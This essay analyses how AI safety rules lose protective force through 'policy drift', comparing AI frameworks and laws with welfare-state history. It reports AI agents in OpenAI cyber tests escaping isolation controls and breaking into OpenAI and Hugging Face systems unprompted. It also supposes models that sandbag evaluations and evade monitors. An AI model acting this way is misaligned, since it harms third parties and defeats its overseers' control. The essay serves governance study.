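# Policy Drift in AI Safety: How Unchanged Rules Lose Protective Force

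## The rules meant to limit AI risk, and what it means for one to protect

Policy drift, a term from political science, is a change in what a rule achieves because circumstances changed and nobody updated the rule. In AI safety, it describes how rules that companies and governments wrote to prevent serious harm from AI systems protect people less as the systems, their uses and their attackers change.

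OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran into something close to this in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, contains its main rules for dangerous models, and most of the safeguards there apply at deployment, when a model goes into use. That was reasonable at the time. OpenAI wrote then that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or hacking, and models that weak are not much of a threat in the laboratory either.

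Then the models got better at hacking. In mid-2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on AI agents, systems that use tools such as a code interpreter or a browser to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The agents ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full ability. They got around the controls that should have isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The safeguards that OpenAI had reserved for release offered no protection because no release had taken place.

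On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that most of it dated back to 2023.

This is an imperfect example of policy drift. The framework did cover some activity inside the company, requiring security controls during the development of a model with strong hacking ability and extra protections before its large-scale internal use. OpenAI had also anticipated the problem, writing in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the highest danger level, which it calls Critical. On 7 August 2026 it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at that level, and eleven days later it was still rewriting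 the framework.

Companies and governments use three main kinds of rule against risks like these. One is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous AI capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them ("frontier" models are the most capable of their day). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and says that framework encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months.

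A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. A developer can move a risk from its safety framework to its usage policy. In April 2025, OpenAI removed political persuasion from its framework and left it to its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in campaigns and lobbying. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would watch for violations after release.

Laws are the third kind. The recent ones mostly pick out models by the amount of computation that went into training them, which legislators count in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. (The count is a running total over the whole of training, not a speed.)

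As of early December 2026, the company frameworks in force include OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic has revised several times; version 3.1 took effect in April. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which describes how its practices align with California and EU requirements. The EU AI Act already binds providers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, also starts in 2027 and requires yearly audits, as PYMNTS reports in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law, though all three states let developers meet some duties by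 following equivalent federal standards, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

### The if-then form

Most of these rules have four parts: a scope (which systems and developers the rule covers), a trigger (the event or finding that requires action), a safeguard that must then be applied, and a means of enforcement by another party.

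The cybersecurity rules in OpenAI's framework cover any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger level that existing safeguards don't already address. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents for internal use only if they substantially advance the frontier.

Stronger safeguards become necessary when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a described level of ability. A model counts as High if, for example, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Staff run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when someone tries hard to get dangerous work out of it. The automated tests have preset warning scores.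 The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask human experts to investigate further.

At the High level, OpenAI must have protections against misuse in place before outside release. At the Critical level, the framework calls on OpenAI to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Enforcement stays inside the company. The committee makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Any employee can report a suspected violation.

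On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model therefore needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI released it two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

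New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) has the same four parts. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. Meeting those thresholds triggers a duty to register with the state and publish a safety framework, and a safety incident triggers a 72-hour deadline for reporting it. Fines run up to $1 million for a violation and $3 million for a repeat, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

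The safeguards in frontier AI rules are largely in the developer's own hands. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks, and reduce them. The laws leave much of the detail to the company, and California's SB 53 does so explicitly. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds the developer itself uses to spot catastrophic risk. If those thresholds become outdated, so does the legal duty to follow the framework, and the developer can remain in full compliance the whole time.

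Usage policies also fit the pattern, though more loosely. Their scope is every customer, the trigger is a forbidden use that the developer notices, and the remedy might be a refusal or a closed account.

### Four parts of protective force

A rule's protective force is how much it reduces the harm it was meant to prevent, compared with having no rule. A year with little harm is weak evidence that the rule works if there would have been just as little harm without it.

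Call the harm to expect with no rule *H*. Some share of it, *C*, comes from systems that the rule covers. (This is a share of the danger and not a head count, since one very dangerous system outside the rule can matter more than ten mild ones inside it.) When a covered system becomes dangerous, the trigger fires with probability *T*. Once it has fired, somebody actually puts the safeguard in place with probability *E*, for enforcement. And a safeguard that is in place prevents a fraction *S* of the harm. The harm avoided is then *H* × *C* × *T* × *S* × *E*, and dividing by *H* gives the protective force:

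*F* = *C* × *T* × *S* × *E*

This example uses invented numbers to compare a rule on the day it was adopted with the same rule, with its text unchanged, three years later.

| Part | At adoption | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the danger covered (*C*) | 95% | 80% |
| Chance the trigger fires when it should (*T*) | 90% | 75% |
| Share of harm the safeguard stops (*S*) | 85% | 70% |
| Reliability of enforcement (*E*) | 90% | 80% |
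| Protective force (*F*) | 65% | 34% |

The rule now prevents about a third of the harm, down from about two thirds, even though no single part lost as much as a fifth of its value. The harm that gets through has nearly doubled, from 35 percent of *H* to 66 percent. An auditor who checked the parts one at a time would find each somewhat weaker but still mostly working. A decline in one part alone can also do this much damage, since halving coverage and leaving everything else as it was at adoption cuts protective force to about 33 percent.

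*F* is a proportion, so if models become more dangerous and *H* grows, a rule that keeps its full 65 percent still lets more harm through. People are then less safe even though the rule has lost none of its force.

Multiplying the four numbers assumes that how well one part works for a given system is unrelated to how well the others work. This may not be true of real rules. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that half the danger comes from ordinary models, for which the trigger and the safeguard both work every time. The other half comes from models that deliberately do badly in tests and also evade monitors, for which each works only half the time. Suppose coverage and enforcement are perfect. On average the trigger and the safeguard each score 75 percent, and multiplying the averages gives a protective force of 56 percent. The true figure is 62.5 percent, because the rule stops all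 the harm from the ordinary models and a quarter of the harm from the others. Multiplying the averages slightly underestimates the overall protection and hides the fact that three quarters of the harm from the second group gets through. It can also overestimate protection, for instance if enforcers relax where safeguards are strong. The formula is useful for keeping the parts separate, but its output should not be treated as a measurement.

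Separating coverage from safeguards helps explain real cases such as the Hugging Face breach, where both fell short. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not extended it to every run in which a model used tools. The agents also got past the isolation controls that were in place. To address both problems, OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for code that models write, and monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain capability. It estimates that monitoring adds overhead of roughly 20 percent of the computation being monitored. Rewording the framework without making these changes would have widened coverage on paper but left protective force about the same.

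The state laws are also narrow in how many models they cover. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above the compute threshold in May 2026. That count doesn't measure how much of the total danger comes from those three.

The trigger can fail even when the rest of the rule works, because it depends on tests that can miss what a model is able to do. OpenAI treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may be able to do, since people keep finding better ways to elicit abilities from the same model. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company frameworks, but in two of those nine, from xAI and Magic, it found no stated intention to test in a way that avoids underestimating the model.

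Safeguards can become less effective when the way people access a model changes. OpenAI describes protections against malicious users that include training a model to refuse, monitoring how customers use it, and limiting access to trusted people. These protections suit a model that runs on the company's own servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that training produced. The developer cannot monitor a downloaded copy or take it back, and whoever has it can train it to stop refusing. The same safeguards, with the same wording, would therefore protect far less against misuse of an open-weight model.

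Evidence on enforcement is thinner, and what exists is unfavorable. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It also cites a tracker of the voluntary promises companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which gave Anthropic a B-minus and other leading developers a C or worse. Outside groups made these assessments, and a firm that tests thoroughly but publishes little could score badly on reporting. The assessments are also limited evidence of how companies will behave under laws that carry fines, most of which are new or not yet in effect. Outside audits would make compliance easier to judge. Legislators removed mandatory third-party evaluation from drafts of the New York and California laws, but Illinois kept it.

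## Policy drift: change through failure to update

The idea of policy drift came out of a puzzle about the American welfare state. Conservatives tried to cut the main social programs in the early 1980s, and again after Republicans won Congress in 1994, but mostly failed. Political scientists who studied these fights, most influentially Paul Pierson, concluded that the welfare state had survived largely intact. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Jacob Hacker (2004) agreed that most of the programs had survived but argued that they protected people less than they used to.

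Much of his evidence is about what happened to families, since the statutes had barely changed. Private health insurance covered more than 80 percent of Americans at its peak and less than 70 percent after the early 1990s. Between 1979 and 1998, the share of workers with insurance from their own employer fell from 66 percent to 54 percent, and among the lowest-paid fifth it fell from almost 42 percent to just over 26 percent. The variance of family incomes over time more than doubled between 1974 and 1998. Even beneficiaries of Medicare, the public program for the elderly, came to spend a larger share of their income on medical care than they had when Congress created the program.

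The federal government had left health insurance for people of working age largely to employers and subsidized it through the tax code. Then medical costs rose much faster than wages. Many employers dropped coverage, which they were already free to do, so no repeal was needed.

Hacker doesn't attribute all of this to drift. Employers also used the freedom the rules gave them to restructure their benefits, and the 1996 welfare reform openly changed the law. Medicaid, the program for the poor, grew, but not enough to make up for the private losses. He calls part of his tally "impressionistic". Still, the decline in protection was large, and anyone who looked only for new laws would have missed most of it.

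### The definition and its four features

In 2004 Hacker defined drift as a change in how a policy operates, or in its effects, without a significant change in its structure. Read literally, that would also cover officials who start applying the same words in a new way. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, are stricter. For them, drift is a change in a policy's outcomes that comes from "the failure to update its rules or structures to reflect changing circumstances", and both the formal rules and their interpretation stay the same. (Reinterpretation is conversion.)

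They describe four features of drift: the rule stays in place with its authority intact, its effects change, new problems arise, and these changes tend to be gradual and hard to see. American labor law has all four. The Wagner Act of 1935 is still the main law on relations between unions and private employers, and Congress last revised it in 1959. About a third of workers belonged to unions at their peak in the 1940s, compared with 6.4 percent of the private workforce in 2018. The decline of unions left many low-paid workers more exposed to wage theft and abuse, with nobody to bargain for them. This change took decades, and no single vote marks when the law stopped working as its supporters had intended.

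An outdated rule can do harm that having no rule would not, because it keeps its authority and may block a better one. The Supreme Court has long read the Wagner Act as barring states from regulating activities that even "arguably" fall under it, so a state that wanted to update bargaining rights for most private employees couldn't simply pass its own law.

Drift tends to be slow, but its definition doesn't require it to be. Galvin and Hacker were thinking of changes like population growth and the rising cost of living. AI can change faster. OpenAI's safety framework was little more than a year old at the time of the Hugging Face breach.

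Slow change also makes drift hard to challenge. To sue in a US court, people must show that they suffered an injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling would put it right. This is difficult when the law is fifty years old and the harm built up gradually. Some people don't even know that a rule affects them. Federal laws from the 1970s let hospitals refuse on grounds of conscience to perform abortions or sterilizations. The number of Catholic hospitals rose by 28.5 percent between 2001 and 2020, largely through mergers. In one survey, more than a third of the women whose main hospital for reproductive care was Catholic did not know that it was.

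### Why rules go without an update

Galvin and Hacker expect drift where political parties are polarized, where veto points are numerous and binding, and where a policy has weak provisions for updating itself.

A veto point is a stage in a decision process where someone can block a change. A congressional committee, either chamber, or the president can block an American bill. A Senate minority can also block it with a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes a large majority to overcome. Filibusters stopped labor law reform in 1992 and 1994, although it had majority support in both houses each time. Each additional veto point makes a bill less likely to pass. If a bill had to get past five veto points, with a hypothetical and independent 80 percent chance at each, it would become law about one time in three.

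Polarization makes each of these obstacles harder to pass because it leaves fewer updates that everyone with a veto would prefer to the existing rule. Drift can eventually loosen the deadlock. As an old rule's effects get worse, some who blocked changes may come to prefer a new rule, even if nobody's values have changed and no one has lost an election. Galvin and Hacker add that in practice big reforms usually also need new lawmakers.

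Provisions for automatic updating, such as tying a benefit to inflation, avoid these obstacles because they require no further vote. Lawmakers who expect trouble later try hard to include such provisions.

The wording of a rule also affects whether it drifts. Hacker expects drift when a policy is hard to replace and also hard to redirect from within. A policy is hard to redirect when its terms are clear and the people applying it have little discretion. If the terms are vague, officials can adapt the rule without asking the legislature. Drafters of safety rules therefore face a trade-off, because precise wording makes violations easier to prove but leaves less room to adjust the rule when circumstances change.

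Drift can happen without anyone wanting a rule to fail, although people often do want that. Hacker's example of deliberate drift starts with ERISA, a 1974 law on pensions and other workplace benefits. A clause that almost no one noticed exempted health plans that employers financed directly from state regulation. Large firms rushed to set up such plans, which let them stop sharing medical risks with other firms. After that, they only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which their lobbying strength made fairly easy. Blocking an update is also less visible than passing a law, which suits people with unpopular aims. In The American Prospect in 2010, Hacker called drift a "passive-aggressive form of politics" and quoted Alan Greenspan, who had said in 1997, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, that governments "cannot adjust sufficiently quickly to a changing environment". Greenspan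 welcomed this, expecting private market forces to take over from government rules that no longer worked.

Scholars disagree about whether drift has to be deliberate. Hacker allowed in 2004 that it might be "wholly inadvertent". Kay and Baines (2019), in *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies*, trace how he and his co-authors later narrowed the idea, so that by 2013 they described drift as the result of people deliberately holding formal rules constant. Shpaizman (2017), in *Policy drift and its reversal*, also defines drift as the result of actors blocking attempts to adjust a policy. Kay and Baines object that a policy can drift when nobody has tried to update it, and that whether people notice the drift and how they respond are separate matters. Galvin and Hacker (2020) take a similar view, writing that drift "does not require active blocking".

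The wider definition is better for safety rules. People lose the same protection whether a lobbyist stopped the update or nobody thought of it, and a definition that required blocking would leave out every case that no one had yet noticed. The cause does matter for fixing the problem. A scheduled review may be enough to correct neglect, but it won't do much against an opponent determined to keep the rule as it is.

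It can be hard to tell whether drift is intended. *Litigating Policy Drift* (Hackett, 2023) suggests looking both at when lawmakers write the rule and at when they later enforce it or pass up chances to change it. Blocking an update is fairly good evidence of intent, as when Republican senators filibustered the For the People Act in 2021, which would have restored voting rights to people with felony convictions. Silence is weaker evidence, because legislators have many other things to do and no one can count the proposals that died before getting a hearing.

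### Frozen numbers and frozen categories

Hackett distinguishes two ways that wording makes a rule prone to drift. Interval freezing ties the rule to an absolute number, while categorical freezing ties it to a defined class of people or activities, whose size or nature may then change.

The federal minimum wage is the standard example of drift caused by a fixed number. Congress set it at $7.25 an hour from 2009, and by 2022 that bought 27.4 percent less. Keeping its value would have required raising it to about $10. In 1934 Congress put a $200 tax on machine guns, short-barreled shotguns and some other weapons. The tax was equivalent to more than $4,000 in 2023 money, enough to stop most people from owning one. It was still $200 when Hackett wrote in 2023, and had lost about 95 percent of its value. The tax was no longer much of an obstacle to owning these weapons, though other legal hurdles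 remained.

The frozen number can also be the size of an agency's staff. Hackett cites 2016 research by Daniel Galvin on the agency that enforces the Fair Labor Standards Act, the law behind the federal minimum wage and overtime pay. The agency had as many investigators as in 1948 but six times the caseload. Employers' legal duties could have stayed just as strict on paper while the chance of an investigator checking on any one employer fell sharply.

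Voting laws show how a rule can affect more people while the category it covers stays the same. In the nineteenth century, many American states passed laws that took the vote away from people convicted of felonies. These laws kept 1.17 million people from voting in 1976 and 6.1 million in 2016, more than a third of them African American. The number rose because imprisonment grew. Legislators contributed heavily to that growth through other laws, so the "changed circumstances" behind drift in one rule can be changes in another.

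A rule can also protect fewer people when they move out of the category it covers. Independent contractors in the United States are not entitled to unemployment benefits, and by some recent estimates they make up as much as 15 percent of workers. As companies such as ride-share firms hire more contractors, unemployment insurance covers a smaller share of the workforce, even though nobody has cut the program.

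Hackett points out that numbers drift mostly because of inflation and population growth, which lawmakers can roughly predict. Categories drift for many more reasons, including new technology and changes in family life. Lawmakers are therefore easier to suspect of intending the drift when they leave a number unindexed than when they write a category that technology later makes outdated.

Replacing an outdated criterion with a fixed number can create a rule that also becomes outdated. In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state could make a company collect sales tax only if the company was physically present there. The justices valued this clear line because they thought it would reduce lawsuits and encourage investment. As shopping moved online, out-of-state sellers gained a growing advantage and states lost revenue. The Court dropped the rule in *South Dakota v.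 Wayfair* (2018), and states replaced it with thresholds, typically $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions within the state. As online trade kept growing, the transaction threshold began to apply to small businesses with little revenue. South Dakota abolished its transaction threshold in 2023, but most of the other states' were still in place that year.

### Drift, disobedience and rules that never worked

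Suppose a firm hires a driver who is legally an independent contractor. If she loses her work, she gets no unemployment benefits. This is drift, because the law is working as written but fewer workers fit the category it protects. Now suppose the firm controls her hours and work so closely that she is legally an employee, but it calls her a contractor anyway. Hackett distinguishes this kind of misclassification from drift. The driver is already in the protected category, and the problem is how someone applied the rule to her.

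Drift is harder to distinguish from disobedience when it causes the disobedience, and a case can be both. If employers underpay workers because investigators have six times as many cases as before, each employer is breaking the law, but they can get away with it because the agency's staff never grew. An observer who recorded only the violations would blame the employers and miss the frozen budget.

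Repeal is easier to recognize than drift because it has a date and usually a vote. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the cash program that most Americans meant by "welfare", kept largely the same basic structure for about six decades until Congress replaced it in 1996. That replacement was displacement, although the program may have drifted before then.

Some rules never worked as intended, which is different from drift. Hackett notes that this distinction comes up in court. Some people who sue over an old policy argue that it was unconstitutional from the start, while others argue that it was once acceptable but became unconstitutional because the world changed, which is a claim about drift. A single measurement can't distinguish between the two. For example, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 finding that few AI firms reported substantive testing is evidence of weak protection,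 but it would be evidence of declining protection only if the testing had once been better.

### What would count as evidence

For about a decade after Hacker's article, researchers had no agreed way to tell drift from other gradual change. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, argued that this was a serious problem for empirical work and set out observable indicators for each process. Galvin and Hacker, drawing on that article and on related work, list these signs of drift:

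- The policy's effects are fairly sensitive to changes in its surroundings.
- The policy doesn't update automatically.
- Realistic revisions or alternatives existed, and decision-makers purposely didn't adopt them.
- Opponents had the means to block a revision or impede the policy in practice.
- Researchers can measure what has changed.
- The period under study is a reasonable one.

The items on rejected alternatives and powerful opponents come from a narrower view of drift, as the result of blocked updates. When present, they can explain much of why a rule drifted, but a rule could also drift from neglect without either.

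Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2016), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, warn that the concept "sets a high bar" for researchers, who have to document something that did not happen. They recommend comparing outcomes, checking whether reforms meant to relieve the drift worked, and paying attention to the time frame. The choice of time frame can change the conclusion. In 2004, Hacker found that Congress had failed to adapt the health system for thirty years. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act six years later, so a study that ended in 2015 would have found a long period of drift followed by a large reform.

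To show convincingly that a rule has drifted, a researcher would first compare its text and official readings at two dates. If either changed in a way that matters, the cause may be something other than drift. The researcher would then need to show that the rule's estimated protective force fell between those dates, and that some change outside the rule could have caused the fall, such as inflation or a new way of hiring people.

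The hardest part is showing that an update would have helped. One way is to study places that did adapt. Hacker compared how much taxes and benefits reduced income inequality in the United States and in twelve other rich countries. The average reduction grew by 10 percent over the period in the other countries. In the United States it shrank slightly between 1986 and 1997, even as inequality before taxes and benefits rose sharply. This suggests that governments could respond to the same broad economic pressures and that the American government didn't. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because the countries differ in many other ways.

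Policy drift in the minimum wage is mostly easy to measure, because the statute sets the amount and the government publishes a price index. How the lost value affected workers' lives is a further question. Drift is much harder to measure for rules against rare disasters, because we can only guess how much harm they prevented in any given year.

### Rules that grow stricter, and rules that were too strict

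Galvin and Hacker distinguish two kinds of drift: contraction, in which a policy's scope or generosity shrinks, and expansion, in which it grows. AFDC is an example of expansion. It started in 1935 as a small program for poor single mothers, and between 1962 and 1995 the number of families receiving it rose fivefold while its basic structure stayed much the same. Conservatives usually gain from drift in social programs, but they lost in this case.

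Limits can tighten in the same way. From 1976 to 2002, an individual could give a federal candidate at most $1,000 per election. Inflation cut the real value of that limit by more than two thirds, so keeping it equally loose would have required raising it above $3,000. Campaigns also became more expensive and more professional. If the purpose was to stop rich donors from buying influence, the unchanged limit may have served it better in 2002 than in 1976, but it also restricted political speech more. Congress indexed the limit to inflation in 2002, which suggests it did not see the extra strictness as a gain.

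An unchanged rule can become so strict that it stops protecting the people it was meant to protect. In 1864, to keep lawyers from overcharging Civil War veterans, Congress set a $10 cap on what a lawyer could charge a veteran for help with a benefits claim. Inflation eventually eroded more than 95 percent of the cap's value. Few lawyers would take a case for that fee, so veterans struggled to get one.

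A rule that began too strict and drifted to a sensible level is harder to judge. Anyone who thinks a firearms tax worth $4,000 was always excessive may be content with $200 and regard the change as an improvement, though it is still drift. The same change will be a loss to someone who wanted the tax to keep machine guns rare.

Hackett also counts laws that require a minor to get a parent's consent for an abortion as rules that loosened, because they now restrict fewer abortions than they once did. Pregnancies among girls aged 15 to 17 fell from 65.1 per 1,000 in 1973 to 15.0 in 2016. This example seems doubtful, because a consent law still applies to every pregnant minor in the state, and there are just fewer of them. Protective force is a proportion, so a rule doesn't lose any when the harm becomes rarer.

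### Drifted from what?

Judging that a rule has drifted requires a standard to compare it with, but Hackett argues that "there is no neutral standard of policy modification." Whether people call an old rule stable or outdated, or an update responsive or arbitrary, depends on whether they support it. Liberals complain that Congress has let the minimum wage erode, while conservatives complain that civil rights measures, such as special election rules for particular places, stayed the same as society changed. Each side wants to update the rules that now hurt its cause and may be happy to leave others alone.

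The objection is serious because a charge of drift can present a political preference as a technical finding. But the concept is still useful. Whatever anyone thinks about minimum wages, $7.25 bought less in 2022 than in 2009. The dispute is over whether that loss was a failure, which depends on the baseline.

Hacker measures drift against a policy's original purpose. He grants that nobody should assume the welfare state will adjust automatically to new risks, but argues that its programs embody aims as well as methods and can fairly be judged by both. On this view, the $10 cap on lawyers' fees failed because it no longer protected veterans, even though it held fees down more tightly than ever. But purposes are often vague or disputed, and some are not worth keeping. AFDC's designers had poor white mothers in mind, so the program moved away from what they had pictured when more Black families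 began to receive it, and hardly anyone today would call that a defect.

Using the original effect as the baseline avoids arguments about what lawmakers wanted, because it only requires asking whether the rule does as much as it did when it began. This works well for sums of money but badly for much else. Even a contribution limit that kept pace with prices would have had a different effect by 2002, because campaigns had changed. Restoring the original effect also makes no sense if that effect was a mistake, as some people think it was with the firearms tax.

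The remaining choice is to compare the rule with the best policy available now. Legislators should ultimately care about this comparison, but it is too broad as a test for drift. It would count a rule that was bad from its first day as having drifted, along with every rule that the person judging it dislikes.

For AI safety rules, original purpose is usually the most workable of the three baselines. Companies and governments wrote many of these rules before the danger arrived, so there was little original effect to measure. When OpenAI published its framework, for example, it still considered its models too weak to pose severe risks. Measured against its original effect, the framework could hardly have drifted by 2026. But its purpose was to keep dangerous models from doing severe harm, and by that standard it had fallen behind as soon as models became dangerous before release.

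## Conversion, layering and displacement: how drift differs from other quiet change

Drift is one of several ways a rule can come to protect people less while its text remains in force. The people who apply the rule may also begin to interpret it differently, or somebody may add a second rule that takes over part of its role. In each case, an outsider may see only that the protection has weakened.

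Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) divides gradual change into four modes, which are easiest to tell apart by what changed.

| Mode | What changed? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The world around the rule | Japan's voters moved to the cities, but the seats in parliament stayed where they were |
| Conversion | The reading of the rule | American courts applied an antitrust law to labor unions |
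| Layering | The surrounding rules | European countries added voluntary pensions beside the public ones |
| Displacement | The text | Congress replaced AFDC in 1996 |

The Japanese example is deliberate drift. The Liberal Democratic Party stayed dominant partly by not moving seats to the growing cities.

Conversion occurs when those who apply a rule reinterpret or redirect it, changing what it achieves while its text stays the same. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade". *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) recounts how corporations then persuaded federal courts that organizing a union was in restraint of trade too. Conversion can also make a rule stronger. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 created a deliberately weak agency to deal with discrimination at work, but the agency's officials and civil rights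 groups took cases to court. Judges read the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

Layering means adding a new rule beside an old one in a way that changes how the old one works. Most rules that legislatures add don't affect existing ones, so they don't count as layering. Mahoney and Thelen's example is a school system that starts offering vouchers. The neighborhood schools keep their rules, but over time the vouchers may draw away the pupils and local money that the schools depend on.

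Displacement, openly replacing one rule with another, is the easiest to spot. A company can still do it fairly quietly, since posting version 3 of a policy in place of version 2 takes no vote and may attract little notice.

Asking what changed won't settle every dispute. The company may have broken its rule, or critics may have misread the rule and the company did what it always allowed. The rule hasn't changed in either case. A critic who alleges conversion therefore needs some evidence that the company has departed from an earlier reading of the rule, or at least from an earlier purpose.

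### Veto points and discretion

Mahoney and Thelen try to predict which mode of change will occur by asking whether defenders of the existing rule can block changes to it and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing it.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders can't block change | Displacement | Conversion |

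Opponents of a poorly defended rule can replace it. If its terms are loose, they may not need to, because they can use the existing rule for their own purposes. Strong defenders can usually stop both moves, since they can also block changes in how officials apply the rule. They have more trouble stopping opponents from adding new arrangements alongside the old one. Social Democrats across Europe, for example, kept conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not keep them from adding voluntary ones. Drift is also hard for defenders to stop, because they have to keep the rule up to date, and a veto can only block changes.

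It is less obvious why drift should need much discretion. Hacker's 2004 article suggests nearly the opposite, that clear rules drift while vague ones invite conversion. Mahoney and Thelen say they adapted their grid from Hacker's work, but they moved drift to the high-discretion column.

They did so because they count neglected enforcement as drift. One of their examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety agency, which has enforced the same laws vigorously under some presidents and laxly under others. In another, drawn from Ato Onoma's research, politicians in Kenya let swindlers sell fake land documents to people who trusted the official ones, giving up the protection of property in exchange for political support. Officials need discretion over enforcement to neglect it in this way.

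Whether this counts as drift depends on the definition. Galvin and Hacker's later definition requires changed circumstances and a stable interpretation. Most of the workplace safety example would fail that test, because when a new president appoints people who inspect fewer factories, the factories themselves may not have changed. Thelen's own 2015 chapter with Hacker and Pierson is closer to Galvin and Hacker's definition. Its conditions for drift don't include discretion, and all of them appear in Galvin and Hacker's later list of signs.

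Distinguishing discretion over what a rule means from discretion over how strictly to enforce it resolves much of the disagreement. A fixed minimum wage leaves almost no doubt about what employers owe, but an agency can still decide how many of them to investigate. Precise wording limits only discretion over meaning, so loose enforcement can weaken both precise and vague rules.

The AI cases below mostly support Hacker's version. OpenAI narrowed a safeguard by relying on wording it called ambiguous. xAI's numerical limit left little to reinterpret, so the company had to argue that the limit didn't apply to its product. The clearest example of drift so far, OpenAI's habit of tying most safeguards to release, came from a fairly clear rule that models outgrew. Mahoney and Thelen's version still helps explain why a company that breaks its own framework may face no consequences, since the company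 usually decides how strictly to enforce it. These cases are few, and watchdogs drew attention to most of them because something seemed wrong, so the cases can't show how often each mode occurs.

The grid has a more general weakness. Capoccia argues in *When do institutions “bite”?* that veto powers and discretion explain only part of gradual change, and that theories of this sort can make rules look too easy to bend. He says a rule is better able to resist change when people accept its categories so firmly that they punish anyone who reinterprets them, and when those in charge can delay reform until interest in it has faded. Both factors bear on company frameworks, where terms like "long-range autonomy" are too new to have a settled meaning and the company decides when the next version comes out.

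### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, covers a model for long coding tasks, the first that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The report describes the High classification as a precaution. The model had passed the preset scores on all three of the company's hacking tests, and although that didn't prove it had reached the High level, OpenAI could no longer rule it out.

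OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists safeguards for models rated High for hacking. One item calls for protections against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the neighboring column, which explains why a model with that rating would be dangerous, includes a condition. There, OpenAI warns that models able to get around controls such as sandboxing (isolating a program from other systems) could undermine its handling of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The framework defines that capability as carrying out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, with no human directing it.

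OpenAI used the model internally without meeting the standard for those protections. It monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not intervene to prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which staff must show that protections work.

OpenAI argued that it wasn't required to apply the protections. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and might suggest that High hacking ability alone required them. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the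 Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

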